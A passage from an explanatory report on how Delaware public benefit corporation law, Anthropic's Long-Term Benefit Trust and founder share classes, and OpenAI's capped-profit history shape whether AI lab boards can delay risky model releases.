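The best-known case is *Dodge v. Ford Motor Company* (1919). Henry Ford's car company was making enormous profits when Ford stopped paying special dividends, saying he wanted to cut prices, hire more people and spread the benefits of industry. The Dodge brothers, who owned a tenth of the shares, sued. The Michigan Supreme Court held that a business corporation exists primarily for its stockholders' profit, and ordered the company to pay a dividend of about $19 million. But the judges let Ford build a huge new factory, because they did not consider themselves business experts. Ford might well have kept the dividend money too if he had argued that cheaper cars would eventually earn more.

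Delaware's closest equivalent is *eBay v. Newmark* (2010). eBay owned just over a quarter of Craigslist, the classified advertising site, and the two men who owned the rest had little interest in making more money from it. They adopted a "poison pill", which would have made it prohibitively expensive for eBay to buy more shares, and said it would protect the site's community spirit. The court struck it down, holding that directors who choose the for-profit form must promote the company's value for its stockholders. It would not accept a policy that openly aimed at something else.

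In July 2026, a judge of Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears company disputes, restated the rule that directors of an ordinary corporation must make the stockholders' interest their goal and may consider other people "only instrumentally to advance that end" (Cook, 2026, *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.*). He also cited *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024), in which a Meta stockholder argued that Meta's board should care about the harm Meta does to the rest of the economy, because most investors own shares in many companies. The court disagreed because directors serve the value of their own company. So the board of an ordinary AI lab could not justify a delay by pointing out that its stockholders also own shares in banks that a cyberattack would hurt.

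Judges apply these rules more leniently than their wording suggests. Under the business judgment rule, a court will not second-guess an informed, good-faith decision by directors who have no conflict of interest. Stockholders who think the board was careless have to show gross negligence, which in Delaware company law means something close to recklessness. A cautious lab can usually find a business reason for its caution, since injured people might sue it, customers might leave after a scandal, and governments might restrict its products. A judge will not check whether the board weighed these risks correctly.

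Courts review directors' decisions more closely when they sell control of the company. In *Revlon* (1986), the cosmetics company's board favored a friendly buyer over a hostile one willing to pay more. Delaware's supreme court held that once a sale is inevitable, directors must get the best price for the stockholders. They may not take less because one buyer would treat employees or the public better.

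### What the PBC statute changes

Delaware created the PBC in 2013. The rules are in eight short sections, 361 to 368, of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter. Ordinary company law applies to a PBC except where these sections change it. The law firm Weil counts nearly two dozen Delaware PBCs that have listed their shares or plan to soon.

A PBC's certificate must name at least one specific public benefit. The statute defines this as a positive effect, or a reduction of negative effects, on people or interests other than stockholders in their capacity as stockholders. Preventing a cyberattack would qualify. In its 2021 certificate, Anthropic promised to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity" (quoted in Willison 2026). The current certificate replaces that phrase with "for the long term benefit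 of humanity". Both versions include developing AI in the public benefit, so a director who wants to release a useful model early can cite that benefit as a reason.

Section 365 requires directors to balance the stockholders' returns, the interests of affected people and the public benefit, but it doesn't specify how much weight to give each. A board meets this requirement whether it gives up $1 billion to prevent $10 billion of harm or decides that $1 billion is too much to give up.

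The same section protects directors who do this. It treats them as having met their duties to the company and its stockholders if they had no conflict of interest and their decision was informed and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning the company's stock is by itself a conflict only if it would be one at an ordinary corporation. A director whose shares would rise sharply on the day of a launch can therefore still vote to launch.

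Under section 365(b), the public purpose also gives directors no legal duty to outsiders. OpenAI wrote in its Charter that its primary fiduciary duty was to humanity, but Delaware's PBC statute creates no such duty. Someone harmed by a model might still sue the lab for the injury, as they could sue any company, but could not sue its directors for failing to balance that person's interests properly.

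At least every two years, a PBC must send its stockholders a statement on how well it has served its purpose. The board chooses its own objectives and standards, and must report them along with the facts measured against those standards and its own assessment of success. The company has to publish the statement or obtain an outside certification only if its certificate of incorporation or bylaws require it. CNA's *What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?* points out that the law requires no independent audit. A lab could satisfy this duty by reporting how many safety papers it published while leaving out every release that its safety team opposed.

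Only stockholders can sue to enforce the balance, and together they must own at least 2% of the shares on the day they sue. At a listed company, they need only 2% or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's value of $1.5 trillion, 2% comes to $30 billion, while $2 million comes to about 24,000 shares at the offering price of $83. The listing therefore made it far easier to take the board to court, both for stockholders who care about safety and for those who want higher profits.

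### Getting in and out of the form

In 2020, Delaware made it much easier for a company to become a PBC or stop being one. Until then, two-thirds of the voting shares had to approve either change. The original law also gave stockholders who objected to their company becoming a PBC an appraisal right, meaning they could demand that the company buy them out at a price set by a court. The 2020 amendments removed both the two-thirds requirement and the appraisal right, according to Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Court of Chancery Holds That Statutory Safe Harbor Protects PBC Directors* (2026).

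Now the board can propose the change and a simple majority of the votes can approve it. A young lab can therefore adopt the form without paying off investors who object. But a later board can abandon it on the same terms, unless the company's certificate of incorporation requires more.

Elon Musk's xAI, now called SpaceXAI, registered in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, that state's version of a public benefit corporation (PBC). Musk sued OpenAI in February 2024 for abandoning its public mission, and by May his own lab had dropped its legal commitment to a public benefit. Hardly anyone noticed until CNBC reported it in August 2025. xAI did not publicly explain the change, so it is hard to know whether the status had ever restrained the company. But the case shows that a frontier lab can drop its PBC status without losing many customers or investors.

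### The first important court ruling

For thirteen years Delaware's courts said almost nothing about the balancing duty. In 2017 the online marketplace Etsy cited this uncertainty as one reason for not becoming a PBC. *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (2026), a law-firm post on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes Cook's ruling in *Drakes Landing* as the first of its kind.

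The case concerned MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students and ran short of cash in January 2025. Two investment funds that had already lent it nearly $109 million offered $20 million more. In return, they wanted the right to turn their old loans into shares at a price that ended up at $2.25, although investors had paid $15.50 a share in 2021. The deal would raise the funds' stake from about 25% to nearly 85%. Holders of more than half the shares objected and asked for a vote. A committee of three independent directors approved the deal without a vote, and stockholders who owned nearly 30% sued.

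Cook dismissed the case. He held that *Revlon* does not oblige a PBC's directors to get the best price, because a duty to pursue price alone would contradict the duty to balance. He also held that the stockholders had to allege facts showing that section 365(b) did not protect the directors, and had not done so. Their complaint that the committee didn't search hard enough for a better offer concerned only their own financial interest. They also argued that the committee had never balanced anything, but they raised this too late and offered no facts to support it.

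Gibson Dunn reads the ruling as suggesting that anyone who claims a PBC's board was uninformed must show that it neglected all three interests. If so, the rule hurts mission-minded stockholders as much as profit-minded ones. Suppose a lab's board studied the profits from a launch for weeks and never looked at a safety test. A stockholder who proved this would have shown that the board neglected the public but not the stockholders' money, so the claim would fail. It would be strange for a court to protect that board, and Cook did not face such a case, so a later judge may well read the requirement more sensibly.

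The ruling has other limits. The stockholders conceded that the directors were independent and had not been grossly negligent, and they never used their right to inspect the company's records before suing. Cook left open whether courts should still examine the sale of a PBC for reasonableness, in a version he called "PBC enhanced scrutiny". A higher court may also disagree with the ruling. Above all, both sides were fighting about money, and nobody claimed that the deal was bad for MPower's students. No Delaware decision appears to have forced a PBC's directors to do more for their public purpose.

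### One delay, three boards

Suppose a lab called Alder, worth $200 billion, has finished a model. Its safety team wants three more months of tests, and the delay would cost $4 billion. The directors think that releasing the model now carries a 10% chance of a cyberattack that does $50 billion of damage, and that the tests would prevent it. The expected damage is $5 billion, so society as a whole would gain from the delay.

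If Alder is an ordinary corporation, the answer depends on who would bear the damage. If lawsuits and lost customers would eventually make Alder pay for all of it, the delay costs stockholders $4 billion but saves them an expected $5 billion, so the board can justify waiting. If Alder would bear only $10 billion of the $50 billion, its own expected loss is $1 billion, and a delay leaves stockholders $3 billion worse off.

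If a board recorded this calculation in its minutes and then delayed the model three months for the public's sake, it would be in the position of Craigslist's owners. It might also lose the protection of the business judgment rule, because Delaware courts consider it bad faith for directors to knowingly pursue something other than the company's good. If the board made the same delay but wrote that a reputation for care would be worth more than $3 billion in the long run, it would probably win in court.

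If Alder is a PBC, its directors can record their real reason for giving up profit. The attack would cost outsiders $40 billion, or $4 billion when weighted by its probability, and the directors may decide that preventing it is worth $3 billion of the stockholders' money. They have to be informed and free of conflicts of interest, but they don't have to pretend that the decision is profitable.

Suppose Alder is a PBC, and a rival offers to buy it for $210 billion and would release the model on the day the deal closes. The board could refuse and stay independent, but an ordinary board can often do that too, if it reasonably believes the bid threatens a sound long-term plan. The two forms differ most when the directors have decided to sell. Suppose a second bidder offers $206 billion and promises to finish the tests. Under *Revlon*, an ordinary board would be under pressure to take the $210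 billion. *Drakes Landing* now makes it fairly clear that a PBC's board may take the $206 billion.

Lawyers used to disagree about whether *Revlon* applied to PBCs. Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, wrote in 2014 that the PBC statute plainly ruled it out. Frederick Alexander and colleagues thought in the same year that courts might still test whether the board had obtained the most total value, and let the board decide only how to divide that value between stockholders and the public. Cook agreed with Strine about what directors must aim for, but left some room for a test like the one Alexander's group described.

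| What Alder's board does | Ordinary corporation | PBC |
|---|---|---|
| Delays, expecting stockholders to gain in the long run | Safe | Safe |
| Delays, knowing stockholders will be $3 billion worse off | Probably a breach | Safe |
| Sells for $206 billion instead of $210 billion so that the tests continue | Probably a breach | Probably safe |
| Releases at once against the safety team's advice | Safe | Safe |

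PBC status changes the answer only in the two middle rows. These cases matter for AI because a company would pay for only a small part of the damage from a very large disaster. They are also the cases where the board has to admit it is making its stockholders poorer.

The stockholders could still overrule the directors without a lawsuit. A merger needs their votes, so they could reject the $206 billion offer, elect new directors at the next annual meeting and take the higher bid if it was still available. Anthropic has guarded against this with special shares that let its Long-Term Benefit Trust elect most of the board. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic also plans to split the board into three groups with three-year terms once most of the founders have gone. Splitting a board this way is an old defense against hostile takeovers. These defenses come from Anthropic's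 own certificate, and another PBC might have none of them.

### Permission is not obligation

The last row of the table matters as much as the two above it. Suppose Alder's directors read the safety team's report, discuss the possible victims for an hour, and release the model anyway. They reason that hospitals and scientists need it, and that the revenue will pay for more safety research. The decision is informed, and none of the directors has a conflict, although all own stock. Showing that no sensible person would approve the release would be nearly impossible, because Cook equates this test with corporate waste, which requires that a company get nothing in return for what it gave, and Alder would get $4 billion.

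In its summary of *Drakes Landing*, the law firm Wachtell Lipton (2026) wrote that PBC directors "can and must balance" the three interests. They do have to balance them, but the statute doesn't require them to favor safety.

A stockholder who wanted to challenge the release would need enough shares to sue, and would probably have to inspect the company's records first. She could not expect the directors to pay damages, because most companies exempt directors from paying for carelessness, and under section 365(c) a failure to balance interests does not count as bad faith unless there is a conflict of interest or the certificate provides otherwise. It is also unclear what the damages would be, since the release made the company richer. She would mainly want a court order to stop the release.

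She would need that order quickly. The stockholders in *Drakes Landing* filed their complaint in August 2025 and asked the court to expedite the case, but it refused, and the case ended nearly twelve months after it began. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from models less than six months old, so a lab could release a model, profit from it and replace it before a judge decided whether the release was lawful. A court can act much faster when it thinks a case is urgent and strong, but directors can meet the legal standard easily, so a strong case is hard to present.

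The protection can also cover people who pressure the board. The stockholders in *Drakes Landing* accused the two funds of helping the directors breach their duties. Because the law treated the directors as having fulfilled those duties, there was no breach the funds could have helped with. An investor who urged a PBC to release a model early could often rely on the same reasoning, as long as the directors' decision qualified for protection and the investor committed no separate wrong.

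Ordinary company law requires directors to pay some attention to safety. In 2019 Delaware's supreme court let stockholders sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people, because the board seemed to have had no system for monitoring food safety. The directors of an AI lab, whether or not it is a PBC, would run a similar risk of being sued if they never asked for reports on dangerous models. But the duty is only to watch for danger, and directors who receive good reports, discuss them and decide to accept a serious but legal risk have usually met it.

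A company can set stricter rules for its directors in its certificate of incorporation. CNA reports that OpenAI's certificate requires its board to consider only the mission, not stockholders' interests, on questions of safety and security. That clause goes well beyond what the PBC statute requires, but it also works only if someone has the power and the will to enforce it.

### Does the legal permission make directors more careful?

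Lawyers who study PBCs mostly agree on what directors may do, but they disagree about whether directors will use that permission and whether the public should rely on it.

In *Corporate Law and Social Risk* (2020), Stavros Gadinis and Amelia Miazad argued that boards of ordinary companies consult employees, customers and critics about the harm their companies might do because these people notice trouble before it turns into a scandal or a lawsuit. On this view, a good deal of caution serves stockholders, and a board can practice it without a special legal form. This fits Alder's first calculation, in which the company would pay for the whole cyberattack, but not the second, because most of the harm there falls on people who could never make Alder pay.

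Roberto Tallarita, the Harvard professor who worried about Anthropic's trustees, has evidence that directors rarely use such freedom. *For Whom Corporate Leaders Bargain* (2021), which he wrote with Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel, examined more than 100 sales of companies to private equity firms. State laws let the directors of all these companies consider employees and communities when selling. The directors negotiated higher prices for stockholders, and often benefits for themselves, but very few protections for anyone else.

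This study is probably the best evidence on what directors do when they may balance other interests against profit but don't have to. It applies imperfectly to Anthropic or OpenAI because a PBC's founders have chosen a public purpose, which the companies in the study had not, and its directors are required to balance the interests. But stockholders at the companies in the study chose the directors and could reward or remove them, and stockholders have the same power at a PBC unless it has made other arrangements. The study therefore gives more reason to care about who picks a lab's directors than about which legal form it uses.

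Jesse Fried, also at Harvard, argues that OpenAI's conversion to a PBC did not solve the underlying problem with its governance, Fortune (2026) reports.

Strine expected the PBC statute to free directors from *Revlon*, but he does not think the public should trust AI companies to restrain themselves. In *Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future*, Strine (2025) cites tobacco, asbestos and opioids as products whose makers paid profits to stockholders and never fully compensated the people they harmed. He thinks large investors now press AI developers for quick returns in the same way. He compares this to a soccer match with a poor referee, where even the cleanest players start to foul to survive.

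He proposes outside regulation, starting with strict liability, which makes a company pay for the harm its AI causes even if nobody can prove it was careless. This would change Alder's calculation without changing its legal form. If the law made Alder pay all $50 billion, its expected loss from an early release would rise from $1 billion to $5 billion. That is more than the $4 billion cost of waiting, so even a board that cared only about profit would wait.

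Liability works less well for the largest disasters. If the attack could do $2 trillion of damage, Alder could pay at most the $200 billion it is worth, and its stockholders would ignore the other 90%. Then either a regulator has to forbid the release or the directors have to care about people who could never collect from Alder. PBC status lets directors who care about those people act on it, but it has no effect on directors who don't.

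### What Anthropic tells investors the status may cost them

Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the board may not resolve conflicts among the three interests in the stockholders' favor, CNA reports. It added that directors who make informed, disinterested decisions are protected from liability. An investor in Anthropic therefore accepts that the directors could deliberately make decisions that lose her money, and that she would probably lose if she sued.

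"We cannot assure you that we will achieve our Company Purpose", Anthropic wrote in a 318-page filing that uses the phrase "Company Purpose" 42 times, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) described the filing as giving the company wiggle room. That is accurate, but most of this leeway comes from the statute, which gives it to every Delaware PBC.

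Public benefit status could cost stockholders money in three ways. The directors might delay or cancel a profitable model. They might accept a lower price for the company, or refuse to sell it. Investors, knowing this, might also pay less for the shares from the start, as Axios suggested some would. If they paid 1% less for a company worth $1.5 trillion, its stockholders would be $15 billion poorer on paper, nearly four times the cost of Alder's delay.

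It is hard to tell whether any such discount exists, because nobody can observe what Anthropic would be worth as an ordinary corporation. Investors put $93.5 billion into the offering after reading the warnings, so they can't have found them very alarming. They may have judged that the directors would rarely use their freedom at stockholders' expense, or thought, like Amodei, that careful models sell better. The warnings would also help Anthropic if it held back a model and its share price fell, because investors would struggle to claim that the company had hidden the risk.

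## Who can make Anthropic keep to its mission?

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, elects four of the company's seven directors, and Anthropic's seven co-founders control the vote on the other three. The Trust could probably use its majority to install a chief executive who would hold back a model. But the founders can apparently overrule the Trust if enough employees join them, so its power is much less secure than it appears.

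### How Anthropic designed the Trust

Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 so that the company's directors would answer to someone besides investors. A special class of stock, Class T, lets the Trust elect and remove some of the directors but gives it almost no claim on profits. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped draft the arrangement as Anthropic's outside lawyers, explained in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the Trust would elect one of five directors at first, then two, then three, as time passed or Anthropic raised more money. Anthropic promised the Trust a majority within four years.

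The Trust has much narrower powers than a board. Anthropic has to notify it of certain actions that could significantly change the company, but the Trust can't veto them. The Trust can ask for any information reasonably relevant to its purpose, though Anthropic may withhold some, such as customers' confidential data. A trustee worried about a new model could therefore ask for the test results and talk to the directors. If the directors ignored her, she could try to persuade the other trustees to replace them.

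The five trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors, but Anthropic's board chose the original five. The trustees must also consult the directors and the chief executive about new appointments, which gives the company's leaders some influence over who supervises them.

Most trusts have beneficiaries, such as the children of a wealthy donor, who can sue if the trustees neglect their duties. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust, which has a stated purpose instead of beneficiaries. According to Morley and colleagues, Anthropic can enforce the trust's terms, and so can groups of stockholders who have owned enough shares for long enough. They describe no similar right for the public, so if the trustees ignored a dangerous model for years, the people it endangered would have little recourse against them in court.

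Anthropic called the Trust an experiment and kept several ways to change it. The trustees could amend it by agreement with the stockholders or, until the Trust could elect a majority of the board, with the directors. A large enough majority of stockholders could also change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic described this as a failsafe and said the required majority would rise as the Trust gained power. Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2026) lists two alternative routes for such a change before November 2025, one of which required 75% of certain votes, but the site rates this figure as only partly confirmed.

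The failsafe would be useful if the trustees were incompetent, but it might also let large investors remove careful ones. In 2024, TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* raised a related worry. Amazon and Google had supplied most of the $7 billion that Anthropic had raised in the previous year, and if the company's structure could not withstand pressure from them, it might struggle to keep its AI safe.

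### The trustees

*Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the four current trustees; a fifth seat is empty. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and used to be a managing director of GiveWell, which evaluates charities. Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank. Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, joined in June 2026. Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who also advises the government on national security, joined in October.

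None of the four trustees became known for work on AI safety. The original five included Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to make AI systems do what their developers intend. Shah is the only one of the five still on the Trust. After reading the prospectus, thezvi wrote that the Trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

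This criticism is fair, but it matters less for the trustees' main job, which is choosing directors. People who have run large institutions may be good at that, and Bernanke also led a central bank that is independent so that it can make unpopular decisions. The criticism matters more if Anthropic's safety team and its executives disagree about a model, because the trustees would have to judge who was right before they replaced anyone. They would need technical advice, and most of the evidence would come from the company.

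The Trust elected Jay Kreps, a co-founder of the software company Confluent, to Anthropic's board in 2024 and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, in 2025. It isn't known to have removed a director. Nobody outside the company can tell whether the trustees have also changed decisions privately, by asking questions or by reminding directors who elected them.

### The founders' share and the other classes

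Anthropic's founders had no special share in the first of its seven draft prospectuses, which left control with the Trust, according to The Legal 500. A later draft added one. Timing probably mattered, since Cloudflare's founders are in court because they tried to add a similar kind of control seven years late. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of stock:

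| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | General matters, with 49.9% of the vote in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
| T | The Trust (one share) | Electing and removing most of the directors | No |
| F | The founders' company (one share) | General matters, with 50.1% of the vote | No |
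| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

Amazon and Google can't vote their Class N shares on general matters, which include the election of the directors whom the Trust does not choose. This largely answers the doubts people had in 2024. The shares generally gain a vote only when a partner sells them to an unaffiliated buyer.

The seven founders hold the Class F share through a company called the Founder LLC, and each has one vote on how to use the share. Libnanews' *Anthropic* notes that a majority normally decides, though some decisions need more. Four founders can therefore usually direct 50.1% of the vote. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela, the company's president and board chair, can't do so even together.

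Public investors get to decide only when the founders are divided. If the founders can't reach a majority, their share normally votes in the same proportions as the Class A shares. Suppose one founder has left, the other six split three to three on a proposal, and Class A holders favor it by 60% to 40%. The founders' share then also divides 60 to 40, and the proposal passes.

### The board's seven seats

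The Amodeis hold two of the three board seats that Class F and Class A stockholders fill, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Anthropic had not yet named the third director when it drafted the prospectus. The Trust fills the other four seats.

This gives the Trust a majority of one, and thezvi describes one of its seats as "trickier" than the others. If the board's nominating committee has to agree to the Trust's choice for that seat, the founders have some influence over the deciding vote, because Daniela Amodei sits on the committee. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors on such a committee but exempts companies with a controlling stockholder. KSL reports that Anthropic qualifies because the Trust elects most of its board. The Trust's majority therefore legally allows Amodei, a company executive, to help pick directors.

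The board also has a safety and risk committee. Its members are Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drugmaker Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Neither is an AI safety researcher, though Narasimhan runs a company that must test its products for years before selling them.

### Who can overrule the Trust?

Most press accounts treat the Trust's power over the board and the founders' 50.1% as separate. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, for example, says the founders control general votes while the Trust appoints and removes most directors. This describes how the company works from day to day, but not what happens if the founders want to change the Trust itself.

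On thezvi's reading of the full prospectus, the founders and the employees can overrule the Trust together, with the employees voting through their Class E shares, but neither group seems able to do it alone. The employees therefore protect the Trust from the founders as long as enough employees refuse to help overrule it.

Thezvi writes that Class E shares are distributed almost entirely in proportion to the stock that employees have pledged to charity. An employee who has pledged $100 million would have about 100 times the votes of a colleague who has pledged $1 million, and a new employee who has pledged nothing would have hardly any say. This favors early employees with large holdings. It may also favor people who care more about the mission than about money, although donors who want to give away as much as possible still have a reason to care about the share price.

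The 2023 failsafe relied on a supermajority of stockholders. If founders had to win 75% of all general votes today, they would need about half of the Class A votes on top of their own 50.1%. Their own Class A shares would supply some of those votes, but they would still have to persuade many outside investors. A rule that relies on employees keeps the decision inside the company, among people who know a lot about its models and whose careers depend on the company.

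Anthropic also planned for the possibility that the Class T share could disappear or pass to a new holder. KSL reports that directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public purpose, even if the new holder had no commitment to that purpose. This safeguard is weak because those provisions leave directors free to choose profit.

### A dispute over a release

Suppose Anthropic has finished a model and the trustees think it needs three more months of tests, but Dario Amodei and the other six founders want to release it next week.

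The trustees can't order Amodei to delay releasing the model. They can't dismiss him either, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, because they have power only over the directors they elect. They can give advice, but they don't run the business or set its strategy. If they only object, Amodei still releases the model.

But the board can dismiss Amodei. If all four of the Trust's directors agree with the trustees, they can outvote the other three and appoint a chief executive who will stop the release. These four don't have to do what the trustees want, though. They have their own duties to the company, and the law lets them conclude that customers' need for the model outweighs the danger. If one of the four sides with the founders, Amodei keeps his job by four votes to three.

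The Trust can then remove that director and elect someone who shares its view. The founders' 50.1% doesn't let them block this, because the Founder LLC has no vote on the Trust's seats. The Trust should therefore prevail on the board if it is determined enough and can fill the seat, but that could take longer than a week, and Amodei might have released the model by then.

If the Trust acts in time and the board replaces Amodei, he and his sister could remain directors, since the founders control the vote on those seats. He would probably also keep his vote in the Founder LLC. According to The Straits Times, a founder can lose membership by quitting, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for "cause", and a disagreement about testing is unlikely to count as cause. But stockholders don't appoint the chief executive, so none of these votes would give him his job back.

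The founders would need the employees' help to get it back. If the two groups together took away the Trust's right to elect directors, the founders could presumably use their 50.1% to fill those seats too, and the new board could then reinstate Amodei and release the model. This would work only if enough employees with Class E shares were willing to strip an independent body of its power because it asked for more safety tests, and many of them might refuse.

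The Trust might get its three months of tests even if it eventually lost. A listed company usually needs several weeks to arrange a stockholder vote, and the new chief executive could hold the model back in the meantime. The founders could move faster if stockholders could act by signing a written consent, which Delaware law allows unless a company's certificate forbids it.

In November 2023, OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, and took him back five days later. TIME reported that Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, spent that weekend assuring investors and customers that the same thing could not happen there. His assurance is hard to accept given Anthropic's structure at the listing, because directors whom investors did not elect could dismiss Amodei, and the founders and staff could then bring him back, this time by a formal vote.

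### Are the founders a safeguard?

The founders' share protects Anthropic well against impatient investors. A hedge fund that bought every Class A share and demanded faster releases would have 49.9% of the vote, and could not elect any directors while the founders stayed united. The structure could also make an unwanted merger or takeover harder, according to the prospectus, as reported in UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*.

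New shares don't weaken this protection, because the founders' share keeps its 50.1% no matter how many Class A shares the company sells. Founders who need a lot of capital normally have to give up control to get it, but Anthropic can sell another $100 billion of stock to pay for computing without giving new investors any more power over a delay.

The founders might also be more cautious than the Trust's directors. If a board with members from Netflix and Novartis wanted to replace Amodei for releasing models too slowly, founders and employees could use the same override to stop it. Anthropic's case for the Founder LLC depends on this kind of trust in the seven founders, whom the prospectus calls "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission".

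But founders' control has no particular connection with safety. Lichtenberg reports that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the US in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, and for years the company resisted stockholders who raised child safety at its annual meetings. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion in a settlement over child safety. If Anthropic's public stockholders ever want more caution than its founders do, the founders will be able to outvote them just as easily.

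The founders also have a lot of money at stake. Each held between 241 and 245 million Class A shares, including some stock options, at the end of September 2026. At the offering price of $83 (CIOL, *Anthropic Prices IPO at $83 Ahead of Nasdaq Debut*, 2026), each holding was worth about $20 billion. Together they were worth about $141 billion, or roughly a tenth of the company. If a long delay cut the share price by a quarter, each founder's holding would lose about $5 billion in value.

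The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their stock, so most of that loss would fall on charities, and a founder would personally lose about $1 billion. The pledge considerably weakens their financial interest but doesn't remove it. A founder who plans to spend $16 billion on fighting disease may find it even harder to lose a quarter of that than to lose his own money, and may sincerely think an earlier release does more good. The trustees, by contrast, gain nothing for themselves or for a favorite cause when the share price rises.

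According to the prospectus, the interests of the founders and the Trust may differ from those of other stockholders. For safety, it matters more that the founders' interests may differ from the Trust's. The Trust can delay a release against the founders' wishes for at least a while, which is a real check that most companies lack. The check would be much stronger if the founders could not remove it.

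### When the founders leave

The founders' share has no fixed expiry date. If the LLC has fewer than three eligible founders for 90 days in a row, the company waits another 450 days and then takes back the share without paying for it. The founders' bloc can therefore last about a year and a half after it shrinks to two people. The Straits Times reports that successors count as well as the original founders, which could make the share last even longer.

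Lichtenberg notes that each founder could give away 98% of his or her shares and still keep a say over the controlling vote. A founder who did so would have far less money at stake in a launch but just as much power to approve it.

The employees' Class E shares expire along with the founders' share. Class A holders would then fill the three seats that the Trust doesn't control, and the Trust would keep its four. The founders and employees could no longer act together against the Trust, although Libnanews notes that the Class T share has its own conditions for amendment.

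The Trust would then be the most powerful body in the company, and the trustees' knowledge of AI safety would matter much more than it does now. But thezvi expects this to happen well after the date by which Anthropic anticipates the "singularity", when AI starts to transform the world faster than people can follow. If he is right, the founders will still control the Class F share when Anthropic faces its most dangerous decisions.

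## How did OpenAI's nonprofit lose its hold over the company?

In 2023 the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit had more formal power than Anthropic's trustees have now. They controlled the whole company and chose their own successors, and neither investors nor employees could vote them out. They dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but he returned five days later and most of them lost their seats. The directors had no way to keep the researchers and the Microsoft computers that OpenAI needed to operate.

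### Donations and the cost of computing

OpenAI's backers committed $1 billion in 2015, but according to OpenAI (2024) it received only $137 million in cash donations, less than a third of it from Elon Musk. Amazon, Microsoft and Google added computing credits and discounts worth at least $102 million. The founders first assumed that good ideas mattered more than huge computers. By 2019 they expected to need about $10 billion to build AGI, and the donations, credits and discounts together came to about 2.4% of that.

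Musk had reached a similar view by December 2018, ten months after he left. In an email that OpenAI later published, he wrote that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough: "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it." In October 2019, Altman said OpenAI would probably need more capital than any nonprofit had ever raised (Vanian, 2019).

At the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Ilya Sutskever, the company's former chief scientist, testified that seeking donations had some "reasonable success" in these years but that the founders agreed they needed a for-profit company. "If there's no funding, there is no big computer," he told the judge, according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that his company had given OpenAI discounted computing until the bill grew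 too large, and then preferred an investment that might earn a return.

The founders were right that donations would not be enough, but their estimate of the money needed was far too low. Ten billion dollars would cover about seven weeks of the commitments Anthropic must meet over the next year.

### The capped-profit company

In March 2019 OpenAI created OpenAI LP, a for-profit company controlled by the nonprofit's board, which could sell stakes to investors and give employees stakes too. Each investor agreed to a cap on returns, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. The first investors could receive up to 100 times what they put in, and OpenAI expected to set lower caps in later rounds.

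Suppose an investor put in $10 million and could therefore receive at most $1 billion. If her stake earned $5 billion, she would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would get $4 billion. If it earned $600 million, she would keep all of it. The cap therefore weakened the profit motive only after people had made an enormous return. Until then, investors and employees gained from each extra sale much as they would at an ordinary startup.

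OpenAI also tried to keep the board independent. Only a minority of directors could hold stakes in the company, and only directors without stakes could vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Investors and employees signed agreements that the Charter came first, even if they lost money as a result. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) quotes a warning that investors should view their money "in the spirit of a donation".

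In *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing*, Irpan (2020) asked what would stop the cap on returns from rising from 100 times to 1,000 times, and whether directors with financial stakes might use their wealth to take over the board's decisions. These worries were reasonable because OpenAI had already changed its structure once and had said it might do so again.

The need for capital soon changed OpenAI's plans. In 2019 it planned to develop new technology instead of commercial products, and hoped to create safe AGI first and work out how to earn a return afterward. By 2020 it had to show that its technology could earn revenue before then, so it built its first product. The directors had the legal power to refuse, but OpenAI would then have struggled to raise more money.

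### Microsoft's money and computers

Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019 and another $10 billion in January 2023. In total it committed up to $13 billion and held 49% of the for-profit company. Fortune (2019) reported that OpenAI capped Microsoft's return too, but would not disclose the cap.

Microsoft had nobody on the board, but OpenAI depended on it for computing power as well as cash. According to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, much of Microsoft's investment was probably in cloud computing credits. The chapter also cites an interview in which Altman said that OpenAI's work would be effectively paralyzed if Microsoft cut off access to its servers.

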